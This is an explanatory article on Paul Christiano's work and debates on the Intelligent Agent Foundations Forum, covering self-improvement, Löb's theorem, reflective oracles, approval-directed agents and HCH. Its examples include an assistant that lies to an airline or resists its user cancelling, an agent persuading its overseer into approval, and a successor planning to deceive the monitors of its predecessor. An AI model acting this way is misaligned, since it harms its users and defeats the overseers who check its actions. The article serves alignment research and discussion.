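# Paul Christiano on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, 2014 to 2018

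## The forum and its move to the Alignment Forum

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a small online forum for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started it in late 2014, opened it to outside contributors in March 2015, and ran it until the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018. Paul Christiano carried on part of his long argument with MIRI's researchers in the forum's posts and comments while he worked out a rival approach to alignment on his own blog.

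Christiano was a computer science doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when Grace interviewed him by email in March 2014 for *Conversation with Paul Christiano on cause prioritization research* (Grace, 2014). His subject was learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from data, and he had already worked with MIRI. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

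### Agent foundations and logical uncertainty

Agent foundations is MIRI's programme of studying idealised agents mathematically to understand how advanced AI could be aligned. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI set it out in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). They start from the premise that a system smarter than the best human brains could probably develop its own tools and strategies for exerting control, so people should be very careful about building one.

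In decision theory, the programme's researchers studied how an agent should choose when other agents predict its choice. They also looked for corrigible designs, meaning ones that do not resist correction, because an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to stop its developers from changing that goal. Another topic, which MIRI called Vingean reflection, was how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself. Researchers also studied agents that are part of the world they model, and ways for a machine to learn human values that nobody has managed to write down.

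Logical uncertainty comes up in nearly all of these. It is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute or prove. For example, the definition of pi determines whether the digit in decimal place 10^100 is even, but nobody has computed that digit. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from one's knowledge and 0 to whatever contradicts it, so an ideal reasoner who knows the definition must give "the digit is even" a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner who has not done the computation would sensibly say 1/2.

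Now suppose a trustworthy program reports only that the digit is not 0. Four of the nine remaining candidates are even, so the sensible probability that the digit is even falls to 4/9. The standard theory cannot treat this as ordinary learning from evidence, because the reported fact follows from the digit's definition and so already had probability 1. Learning it changes no other probability. The standard rules therefore cannot explain why 4/9 is the right answer, or why 1/2 was a reasonable place to start.

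MIRI wanted rules for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could work out with enough computation, such as a distant digit of pi. An AI that tries to predict another program, or a later version of itself, usually faces this uncertainty, because it may have the complete source code but lack the time to run it. Christiano was also interested in the problem. He had written about practical algorithms for it, and in his blog post *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he agreed that it raised open philosophical questions.

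### Founding and rules

Many of the forum's first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from LessWrong, a group blog about human rationality and AI. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to decision theory research, first urged the forum's creation. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, the launch announcement on LessWrong, Fallenstein wrote the code with Alice Monday and Elliott Jin. Fallenstein opened the site before it had a name and asked users to suggest one.

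LessWrong had hosted this kind of work before. This caused some embarrassment when academics whom MIRI had sent there to read about decision theory wondered why the same site carried discussions of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Fallenstein also wanted MIRI to share its backlog of results sooner. These were easy enough to write up, but their purpose was hard to explain to newcomers, and readers of a dedicated forum would already know the background.

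For several months only invited people could write on the forum, though anyone could read it. On 18 March 2015 MIRI publicly announced the forum as a place for technical discussion of the problems in MIRI's research agenda and similar problems. In the announcement, MIRI highlighted eight articles already on the forum, including three by Fallenstein and one by Christiano, "Stable self-improvement as a research problem".

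In the launch-day post *Welcome new contributors*, Patrick LaVictoire described the aim as work on goal systems that would hold up even in a machine that could outthink its developers and modify itself or build successors. The fear was of machines "getting stuck on some proxy for the real goal".

MIRI loosely based the forum's tiered membership on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Full members could post, comment and "Like" other people's contributions. Outsiders could sign in with a Facebook account and submit links to work published elsewhere, such as on Medium. Only members could see a link at first. One Like from a member let members reply to it, and a second made it visible to everyone. Outsiders who had submitted a few good pieces of their own could expect an invitation to join. These were MIRI's draft rules just before the launch, and it expected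 to adjust them as the forum grew.

The rules about subject matter caused more trouble. LaVictoire's welcome post listed general advances in AI and machine learning, general philosophy of mind, effective altruism and "non-technical philosophizing" as off topic unless a post applied them directly to MIRI's problems. One LessWrong reader called the result an ivory tower. The reader argued that theory and engineering usually advance together, and that MIRI could learn more from constraining a real recommendation engine, such as one that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics, than from models of agents with unlimited computing power.

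A commenter who did work for MIRI answered that the forum would welcome a post on why deep learning can or cannot learn human values, but not a report of how deep learning performs on its usual tasks. The commenter also defended starting from unlimited computing power, arguing that the unlimited problem is easier and that it is hard to say much about the realistic problem without first making progress on the unlimited one. The critic still had a point about the forum's boundary, because a researcher who expected advanced AI to come out of ordinary machine learning could post there only by addressing MIRI's questions.

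### The Medium blog

Christiano was such a researcher, and he also wrote a blog on Medium, first called AI Control and later AI Alignment. There he developed the idea of act-based agents, AI systems that choose each action according to their user's short-term preferences or approval. Two of the central texts of that approach, *Approval directed agents* and *Humans consulting HCH*, appeared on the blog.

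The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. Its *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) gives the sum as $50,000 and reproduces Christiano's summary of the project. He proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if asked, which might keep the safety of human control without the time it takes. He warned that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might have to judge matters too complex for an unaided person.

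The money came from the first round of a programme that gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Christiano received less than a third of the average amount.

A second copy of much of the blog went up on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing on mathematics and AI alignment that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky helped start. Christiano's index page there, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, dates from 2 February 2016 and has 41 pages under it.

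The blog and the forum were separate publications with overlapping readers. During the 2017 debate on messy AI, meaning AI whose reasoning comes from search or training rather than its builders' design, one critic used the forum to summarize a disagreement he and Christiano had been having in the blog's comments. Christiano replied on the forum and referred back to the blog for part of his answer.

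### The replacement

On 10 July 2018, Raymond Arnold presented a successor to the forum, built on LessWrong's software, in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. The LessWrong and IAFF teams had been discussing the idea for several months. Arnold wrote that some features of the old site's design made it hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. Arnold also wrote that the old site's focus, agent foundations, was "one particular paradigm", that the AI landscape had shifted, and that researchers with other approaches needed to be in the same conversation.

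That second reason is almost a concession of the point the LessWrong critic made in 2015. The developers of the new site listed IAFF and Christiano's blog among the scattered places that published alignment research, and complained that none of them suited discussion among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field. They also asked 34 people with invitations to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. On a five-point scale, new MIRI-style theoretical work averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning work in the style of OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2. The respondents had chosen to join a broader forum, so the survey is weak evidence about IAFF's own users, but it doesn't support keeping the two kinds of work apart.

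The new site also let outsiders join discussions sooner. IAFF had asked newcomers to submit links and wait for Likes. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment straight away. Only members could comment on the Alignment Forum itself, but a moderator or member could promote an outsider's good comment from LessWrong.

The AI Alignment Forum fully launched on 29 October 2018, after a closed test and two months of open beta. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka wrote that the site would replace IAFF, which MIRI had "built and maintained for the past two years". IAFF had existed for longer than that. At least one post is from November 2014, and the forum opened to the public three years and seven months before the launch of its replacement. Habryka said that IAFF would shut down over the following weeks, that his team was working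 with MIRI to import everything on it, and that the old addresses would forward to the new ones.

### Which texts were on the forum

The import preserved a good deal but also made it easier to credit the forum with things that were never published there. Posts imported from IAFF have the string 5bd75cc58225bf067037 in their addresses, which is the best quick way to identify them on the Alignment Forum. The string's first eight characters, read as a hexadecimal count of seconds since the start of 1970, give the evening of 29 October 2018 UTC, which fits a bulk import on launch day.

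Other features of the Alignment Forum can mislead readers about where a text first appeared. The site puts the label "Personal Blog" above imported posts, including MIRI's own welcome messages to IAFF users, but the label is a LessWrong category and has nothing to do with Christiano's blog. The site's wiki now also holds Arbital's index of his blog. In the weeks after the launch, Christiano republished a number of blog texts on the Alignment Forum, including *Approval-directed agents* and *Humans Consulting HCH*, as part of a series called *Iterated Amplification*. Their presence there is not evidence of whether IAFF carried them.

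Christiano's early post on self-improvement certainly appeared on the forum. MIRI listed it at the launch, and Fallenstein had already answered it there on 21 November 2014, in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014). The blog's text on the subject has a slightly different title, with "an AI safety problem" in place of "a research problem". The two probably share an origin, but a quotation from the blog version may not match the forum post.

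His comments are easier to place because they appear under other people's posts. Two are under Fallenstein's reply, and he wrote long ones in the 2017 debate on messy AI.

The list of Christiano's contributions to the forum is incomplete when it comes to links to his blog. Arbital's index shows what the blog contained, from *The steering problem* to *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, but does not record which entries Christiano or anyone else also submitted to IAFF. A link on the forum would have brought a blog text to the attention of MIRI's researchers without making it a forum post. For most of the 41 pages, it is unknown whether anyone posted a link, so they can safely be described only as blog posts.

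## Self-improvement and reasoning about oneself

MIRI's researchers expected that a sufficiently capable AI would rewrite its own program or build successors, and they wanted to know how it could do so and still keep its goal. The agent has to decide whether to make the change beforehand, and it can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do. It needs some general reason to think that the successor's actions will serve the goal.

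*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces a MIRI paper on the problem, presents mathematical proof as a possible source of that reason. Statistical testing does not suit changes that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals. Small risks also add up. If an agent makes a million changes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal survives all of them only about 37% of the time. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step.

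### Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent A acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is good. T is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A is considering building B, a faster agent that has the same goal, follows the same rule and also uses T. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves it good. To approve B, A has to infer from this that B's actions will be good. A's approval also has to be a theorem of T, so T would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

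Löb's theorem rules this out. If T proves the statement "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. So if T could prove that statement for every sentence S, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can therefore prove the statement only for sentences it already proves, which doesn't help an agent that doesn't yet know what its successor will do.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can deduce that T does not prove S. This is equivalent to T being consistent with "S is false", so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, so T contradicts "S is false" and therefore proves S.

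A could still approve a successor that used a weaker system, one that T can prove sound. That successor could only approve a successor with a still weaker system, so each agent would have less reasoning power than the one before.

Fallenstein, who called this obstacle the "Löbstacle", described how the theorem prover Milawa gets around it. Milawa starts with a small proof checker and replaces it with a more powerful one if given a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one would also have accepted. The code that swaps the checkers is in a protected layer that never changes, so nobody has to prove anything about that code. Fallenstein thought a protected layer might be enough for an AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks. It seemed very problematic for an AI acting in the world, because it would tie the AI to one architecture and treat part of the AI as outside the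 world.

MIRI also wanted to see reflection working in code. In replies to reviewers, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI said that a project using the theorem prover HOL had gone slowly because HOL was unpolished. One aim of the project was to encourage researchers in automated theorem proving to build tools for systems that change over time.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano doubted that any of this was a special problem for AI safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates every quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A considers an outcome in which another agent B exists, either a new design or a later version of A. The value of that outcome is another quantity for A to estimate. Since A estimates as well as we do, its estimate won't be predictably too high or too low, so it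 will give B's existence the right weight in its decisions.

A can decide whether to build B by comparing expected values, without proving that B is safe. Suppose carrying on unchanged is worth 100, and B would be worth 120 if it kept the goal and 0 if it didn't. If A is 90% confident that B will keep the goal, building B has an expected value of 108, so A should build it. At 80% confidence the expected value is 96, so A should leave things as they are.

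Christiano concluded that stable self-improvement is a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. He thought researchers would probably solve it on the way to human-level AI and, if they hadn't, could safely delegate it to such an AI. He preferred to work on other parts of the safety problem.

The argument here follows the blog text. The forum post shares at least the main argument, since Fallenstein's forum reply takes from it the phrase "reason as well as we are", improvements of about 30% each, and a total of "tens" of improvements, all of which are in the blog text. Fallenstein doesn't mention the blog's discussion of standards of reasoning or its self-referring sentence, so those are safer to cite from the blog.

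Christiano considered three reasons to work on the problem anyway. One is that self-modification needs very high confidence, so a careful AI might refuse every risky change, and less careful competitors would then overtake it. He answered that an AI that reasons as well as humans would also judge a system's reliability as well as they do. This leaves the question of how much people gain by doing the work early, and he guessed that they gain little.

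His guess depended partly on the number of changes. People who worried about self-modification talked of billions of changes. Christiano pointed out that ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3^10, or about 13.8, and by then the AI's ability to design AI has made the earlier work obsolete. Saving up small changes until they amount to 30% slows the AI only a little, since even just before an upgrade the old version works at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the new one's speed. With only ten changes, a 0.1% risk of corruption at each adds up to about 1%. That is still a lot for an irreversible mistake, but it doesn't obviously require mathematical proof.

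He also thought dangerous bugs were unusual, because such a bug would have to stay hidden and leave the program working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises. Earlier versions of the program could watch their successors at work, and a surprise would probably not defeat several supervisory systems at once. Software security is harder because attackers search for improbable failures, and Christiano saw no comparable adversary in AI design.

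Another reason for early work is that mistakes in the AI's standards of reasoning might be permanent. If its designers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the AI will regard it as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano replied that a reasoner who wants to predict the world will provisionally accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. He thought people had arrived at their rules of logic in much the same way, by debating them and fitting them to the facts.

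This works better for some parts of mathematics than for others. No list of axioms in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has the ordinary natural numbers as its only model. An AI that started with uncertainty over such lists might never arrive at the concept of natural numbers that people have in mind. It could perhaps accept set theory because it is useful and define the natural numbers from there. That is roughly what Christiano's view predicts, though something may be lost.

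The remaining reason is that self-improvement is a good test case for theories of logical uncertainty. Christiano agreed, but he didn't think this was MIRI's motivation. He also thought it called for different methods. In his view, an agent should treat its own judgements as it treats those of wise peers, as evidence, which new considerations can overturn.

His example was the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose an agent learns that it assigns the sentence 49% probability. The sentence is then true, so the agent changes its mind and believes it. Learning what it believed gives the agent new evidence, which overrides the old belief.

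Christiano's answer is sensible for a single step, where the sentence refers to the agent's belief before it learned the 49% figure. But the problem returns if the sentence refers to the agent's current belief. Once the agent raises its probability to 99%, the sentence is false, and the agent should lower that probability again. The sentence is also false at exactly 50%, so his answer doesn't give the agent a belief it can settle on.

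### What the argument assumes

The argument starts with an agent that already shares our values, and building such an agent is most of the alignment problem. An agent with slightly wrong values could be just as good at judging successors, and would approve those that kept its mistakes. Christiano therefore showed at most that self-improvement adds no separate difficulty once somebody has built an aligned and competent agent.

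The assumption about estimation is also stronger than it looks. An agent that picks the best-looking of many designs will tend to pick one it has overestimated, even if its errors average out over all the designs. By assumption, A would correct for this, as a good statistician does. But A then has to accurately judge unusual designs that it selected for looking good, where it has the least experience.

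In a forum reply, Fallenstein, who hadn't considered the argument before, accepted that a human-level agent might safely make ten or twenty improvements of 30%, for a total gain of 13 or 190 times. The resulting agent could then invent a way of reasoning reliable enough for an intelligence explosion, a longer series of much more radical changes. Fallenstein added that the first agent must have a clean design that its builders understand, because otherwise nobody could be confident that the monitors would notice a successor planning to deceive its predecessor.

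Fallenstein's main doubt was whether people could build such an agent in time and know that they had succeeded. They would need good grounds to believe that it was pursuing the goal they gave it, and that its reasoning would be reliable on problems they had never tested. Formal proofs can provide such grounds in many areas, but not for the mathematical philosophy the agent would have to do. Its builders couldn't follow its reasoning about agents several generations ahead, and they couldn't observe many intelligence explosions to measure how often they went well.

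By Fallenstein's account, Yudkowsky was more worried about the agent's goals than about its reasoning. He initially thought its reasoning would probably be sound if it proved fifty interesting theorems that top mathematicians found correct and insightful. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't test everything. For example, an agent might discover that the world doesn't contain the things its goal refers to, or it might have to stop thinking of itself as separate from its environment. Yudkowsky apparently changed his view considerably in response.

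Christiano narrowed the disagreement in his comments under the reply. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the main difficulty was getting an agent to pursue the right goal, but doubted that work on stable self-modification helped much with that. He counted Fallenstein's untested cases as part of making good predictions about the world, and he gave formal proof no special role. Persuaded in part by Christiano, Fallenstein planned to try a wider range of approaches but would still use something like formal proof for certain tasks.

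Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether the agent would want to improve itself at all, and argues that people's reasons to fear more capable AI also apply to an AI considering an upgrade. Some AIs might not recognise the danger, and others might solve the alignment problem and go ahead safely. Christiano's agent would also refuse if it couldn't tell what its successor would value. Refusing might be correct, but it would raise his worry about less cautious competitors again.

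### Reflective oracles

Agents also run into self-reference when they try to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. Nor can both predict correctly by some other method, because the matcher would copy the mismatcher's choice while the mismatcher did the opposite of the matcher's.

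Game theory normally avoids this by letting players randomise. But it also describes the players separately from the rest of the world, although real players are physical objects in it. Fallenstein wanted a model in which an agent could treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment.

Fallenstein (2014) proposed such a model on the forum in *Topological truth predicates*, using the language of set theory and drawing partly on Christiano's earlier work on probabilistic logic. Christiano liked it but feared few people could follow it. In a comment, he suggested using computer programs with access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. He had discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop.

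Fallenstein developed the suggestion in four more forum posts, which jessicata (2015) lists in order in *Forum Digest*: "Oracle machines instead of topological truth predicates", "Simplicity priors with reflective oracles", "Multibit reflective oracles" and "Single-bit reflective oracles are enough". Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) then published the main results outside the forum in the paper *Reflective Oracles*.

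A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. M may flip coins and consult the same oracle, and it must finish with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. Roughly, the question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
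- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle avoids paradox because it can randomise in the last case. Take a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would always have to answer 1, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making x equal to 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle answers at random and the program outputs 1 half the time, which gives the stable answer that Christiano's self-referring sentence lacked.

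Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, with a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem used in the standard proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

They then built agents that follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. An agent choosing between actions 0 and 1 can't simply simulate the results, because the simulation might contain an agent that is simulating it in turn. Instead it uses a test program. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the program subtracts the utility of action 0 from that of action 1, adds 1, divides by 2, and outputs 1 with the resulting probability. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half, and takes the answer as its action. If action 0 has utility 0.8 and action 1 has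 utility 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0, the better one.

In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability k, the matcher's test program outputs 1 with probability k. If the matcher plays heads with probability m, the mismatcher's test program outputs 1 with probability 1 − m.

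If k is above 1/2, the matcher always plays heads. The mismatcher's test program then never outputs 1, so the mismatcher always plays tails and k is zero, which is a contradiction. A value of k below 1/2, or any value of m other than 1/2, leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore play heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The oracle must also answer each question independently, even when a question is repeated. Otherwise the mismatcher could ask the matcher's question, see the answer and play the opposite.

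In general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. Every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Many oracles give the same equilibrium, because each also contains answers about other things. Fallenstein had explained this in a forum comment before jessicata called the correspondence one-to-one. The choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the agents play, so the model doesn't explain why they would settle on one rather than another. Fallenstein confirmed that two such agents would defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not recommend this behavior.

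Early versions of the oracle gave no useful answers about programs that never finish. Fallenstein (2015) fixed this in *Multibit reflective oracles*, drawing on a comment thread with Christiano. If a program stops producing output, the new oracle fills in the missing probabilities arbitrarily but consistently. This made it much easier to define a version of the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight and comes up again in the debate on malign predictors. Researchers could also define a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, that can reason about worlds containing copies of itself. The original AIXI cannot, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

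No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle in full. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that any method for finding Nash equilibria will produce the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions, provided there is a limit on how often each program consults the oracle. The first existence proof for the general case gave no way to construct one, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, though not all reflective oracles are. A program can produce guesses that eventually converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are.

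Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended this result to programs with more than two possible outputs. They applied it to an old problem in game theory. Players who update their beliefs learn to predict each other if they start by giving some probability to the strategies the others use. Earlier researchers had guaranteed this only for small classes of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a class that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known game that repeats forever, the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. The team proved a similar result for unknown games, with players who sometimes pick a hypothesis at random and act as if it were true.

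This is far from a self-improving AI, but it bears on Christiano's argument. An agent with a reflective oracle can compare the expected value of building a successor with that of not building it, even if the successor uses the same oracle. It doesn't need a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. In that idealised setting, Christiano is right that a successor's value is just another quantity to estimate. But the agent and its successor have the same oracle and unlimited computing power, so the setting leaves out the harder part of MIRI's problem, where an agent has to trust something that reasons better than it does.

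### Decision theory and reinforcement learning

In a short thread from December 2015, Christiano discussed how theories of this sort might relate to practical machine learning. *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) linked to a draft about updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent following UDT picks the policy that looks best before it makes its observations, then sticks to it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from rewards.

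Christiano's first objection was that the main decision theories would all agree in the draft's setting. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for. The two can disagree only if the agent's choice of policy is correlated with something it doesn't cause, such as the choice or beliefs of another agent. In the draft, as he read it, a policy affected the world only through the agent's actions, so the two theories would always agree. UDT would agree too, because what an agent plans to do after an observation matters there only if it makes that observation.

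He suggested that forgetfulness might be an exception. If an agent keeps no record of its past states, its policy affects what it should believe about where it is now, as well as what happens next. As far as he knew, people handled such cases only by searching directly for a good policy, which amounts to UDT if the episodes are independent.

IAFF-User-111 replied that Christiano had misread the model, which gave the probability of a whole history given a policy. That probability could include correlations that the policy did not cause. Christiano agreed. He had assumed that the model only predicted each state from the previous state and action.

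He then raised a problem for agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour. Normally one can calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. But if one trained model predicts the expected value and another predicts the probabilities, their predictions may be inconsistent. For a quantity that is either 0 or 1, one model might give 1 a probability of 60%, which implies an expected value of 0.6, while the other predicts an expected value of 0.5. Christiano thought this would be an interesting issue to pursue for anyone trying to connect the theory with practical algorithms.

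## Act-based agents, approval and early amplification

Christiano proposed act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky, as an alternative to AI with a long-term goal. The blog post *Act-based agents*, also published on Arbital, introduces the name and brings together three designs that Christiano had described before.

### Three ways to book a trip

Suppose Hugh asks an AI assistant to get him to a conference in Lisbon. If the assistant's long-term goal is for Hugh to reach Lisbon as cheaply as possible, it ranks its actions by how far they advance that goal. It then has a reason to stop Hugh from cancelling, because a cancelled trip is a failure, and to lie to the airline if that gets a lower fare. The goal rules out neither, so the designers have to anticipate such cases.

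An approval-directed agent estimates how Hugh would rate each possible next action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. For example, it would expect Hugh to give a high rating to searching for fares and a low one to lying to the airline. Hugh rarely has to rate anything because the agent predicts his ratings. In the blog text reproduced as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano points out that Hugh could therefore oversee many such agents at once, and that the imagined Hugh could have hours to think, as well as assistants and powerful computers.

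An imitation learner does what Hugh would do, or what he would tell it to do. If Hugh always checks the same two airlines and never considers the train, the assistant will do the same.

A narrow value learner works out Hugh's short-term instrumental preferences, the things he wants now as a means to something else, such as a valid ticket and the freedom to change it later. The assistant may search thousands of routes to satisfy these preferences, which Hugh would never do himself, but it doesn't consider whether the conference is good for his career.

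The designs could lead to different choices about a cheap journey on two separate tickets, where a delay to the first flight would leave Hugh stranded. The approval-directed agent buys the tickets if it expects Hugh to rate that choice highest after thinking it over. The imitator buys them only if Hugh would have found them and taken the risk. The narrow value learner weighs the saving against the risk as it thinks Hugh would want.

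Christiano wasn't sure what made a preference narrow. A chess player might want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect and lead a fulfilling life, and it is hard to say where in that series the dangerous kind of preference begins. A later note, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, uses a more exact phrase and explains it with the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests at once. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. Hugh's short-term preference on reflection would be the next step he would want if he had plenty of time to think.

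The assistant's behavior also depends on how Hugh rates its actions. Suppose it is driving Hugh to the airport and thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge on the way will collapse, but believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the assistant crosses. Christiano proposed making the ratings reflect how bad the outcomes are. If Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the assistant takes the detour.

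### The robustness argument

Christiano thought act-based agents could survive errors that would be disastrous in an agent with a long-term goal. Even a very rough model of people predicts that Hugh would not approve of an action that kills him, would not take it himself and does not want it as a means to anything else. It also predicts that he wants the assistant to ask him when in doubt and not to manipulate him. So an assistant that misjudges his taste in hotels will still ask, and his answers will correct it. Christiano compared the acceptable behaviours to a massive crater around the ideal one, with designers only needing to land somewhere inside it.

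He also expected failures to be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, the assistant does careless work and somebody soon notices. An agent pursuing the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake.

According to Christiano's account in the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a system might learn the wrong general rule about people. It might learn that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get "utility" or the rules of decision-making slightly wrong. It would then predict that people would approve of the action that scored highest by its own version, even if that action killed the user.

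Christiano was unconvinced, since a person can see that the prediction is comically bad, and he asked how hard it would be for a machine to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain. He conceded that this might look easy only because we are humans predicting humans. That is a large concession, because a system can predict ordinary choices very well with either the right rule or Yudkowsky's wrong one, and the two rules give different predictions mainly for actions that nobody has ever proposed. The robustness argument depends on the system becoming uncertain in those cases and asking.

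Ryan Carey, another commenter, distinguished between picking at random from the kinds of actions people take and searching for the action with the highest score. Suppose a model is right about almost everything but gives the top score to one disastrous action out of a million possible ones. An agent that picks at random takes that action about once in a million choices, while an agent that always picks the top score takes it every time. The error is therefore a much bigger problem for the approval-directed agent, which searches for the best rating, than for the imitator, which only has to act as Hugh typically would.

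Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust learning. In another exchange on Arbital, about an AI told to paint all the cars pink, Christiano said the AI should treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. He expected the AI to learn to avoid plans with huge side effects, because the user would reject them. The other side did not expect this to be easy to learn.

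### Is an approval-seeker still a maximiser?

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice collects doubts about whether these designs really differ from goal-directed agents. An approval-directed agent still maximises a score, so it might trick its overseer into giving a high one. For instance, the assistant could describe a bad hotel so persuasively that Hugh would approve of booking it.

Christiano's main answer was to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well as its actions. The agent would look for a persuasive description only if Hugh approved of looking for one, which he wouldn't. Christiano had three big concerns about the design, and he thought the most important was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like this without goal-directed parts inside. He thought that if developers simply searched for programs that behaved well in tests, they would have little control over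 those programs' internal goals.

Rice lists another reply, that the agent chooses one action at a time, so a plan to brainwash Hugh over a month fails unless he would approve of each step when it came. As Rice notes, this depends on what counts as one action. "Write Hugh an email" is a single action, and one email can be manipulative. The reply therefore works against long schemes but not against a single manipulative message, for which Christiano needed an overseer able to recognize the manipulation.

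Christiano's designs needed a capable overseer anyway, because all three have only as much foresight as their user. If Hugh can't see why an action helps, the assistant won't take it. Christiano accepted that users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thought this was realistic because a user could spend days on a decision that the AI made in seconds, delegate it to trusted people, and get help from other act-based agents.

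### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's January 2016 blog post, *Humans consulting HCH*, describes an ideal form of that help. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. He considered it his best precise model of a person's enlightened judgement, though a pretty problematic one.

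In a finite version, Hugh wants to know which trip to book, and he asks ten copies of himself about things like fares, hotels and visas. Each copy asks ten more, and each of those asks another ten, who answer without help. The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. If each works for an hour, Hugh gets about 28 forty-hour weeks of work, although nobody works for longer than an hour or reads more than ten answers.

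This helps only if the copies' work combines to solve the whole problem. One copy might find a cheap connection through a third country while another checks the visa rules for Portugal, and nobody asks whether Hugh needs a visa to change planes. Mistakes also accumulate. If each person makes a serious mistake one time in a thousand, the chance that none of the 1,111 makes one is only about a third. Copies can check one another's work, but that uses up questions.

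In a comment on the republished post, *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), cousin_it raised a further problem with the infinite version. The definition requires a self-consistent set of answers, and there may be many such sets. For example, if Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, any answer fits the definition. This can't happen in a finite tree, because the people at the bottom have no machine to repeat.

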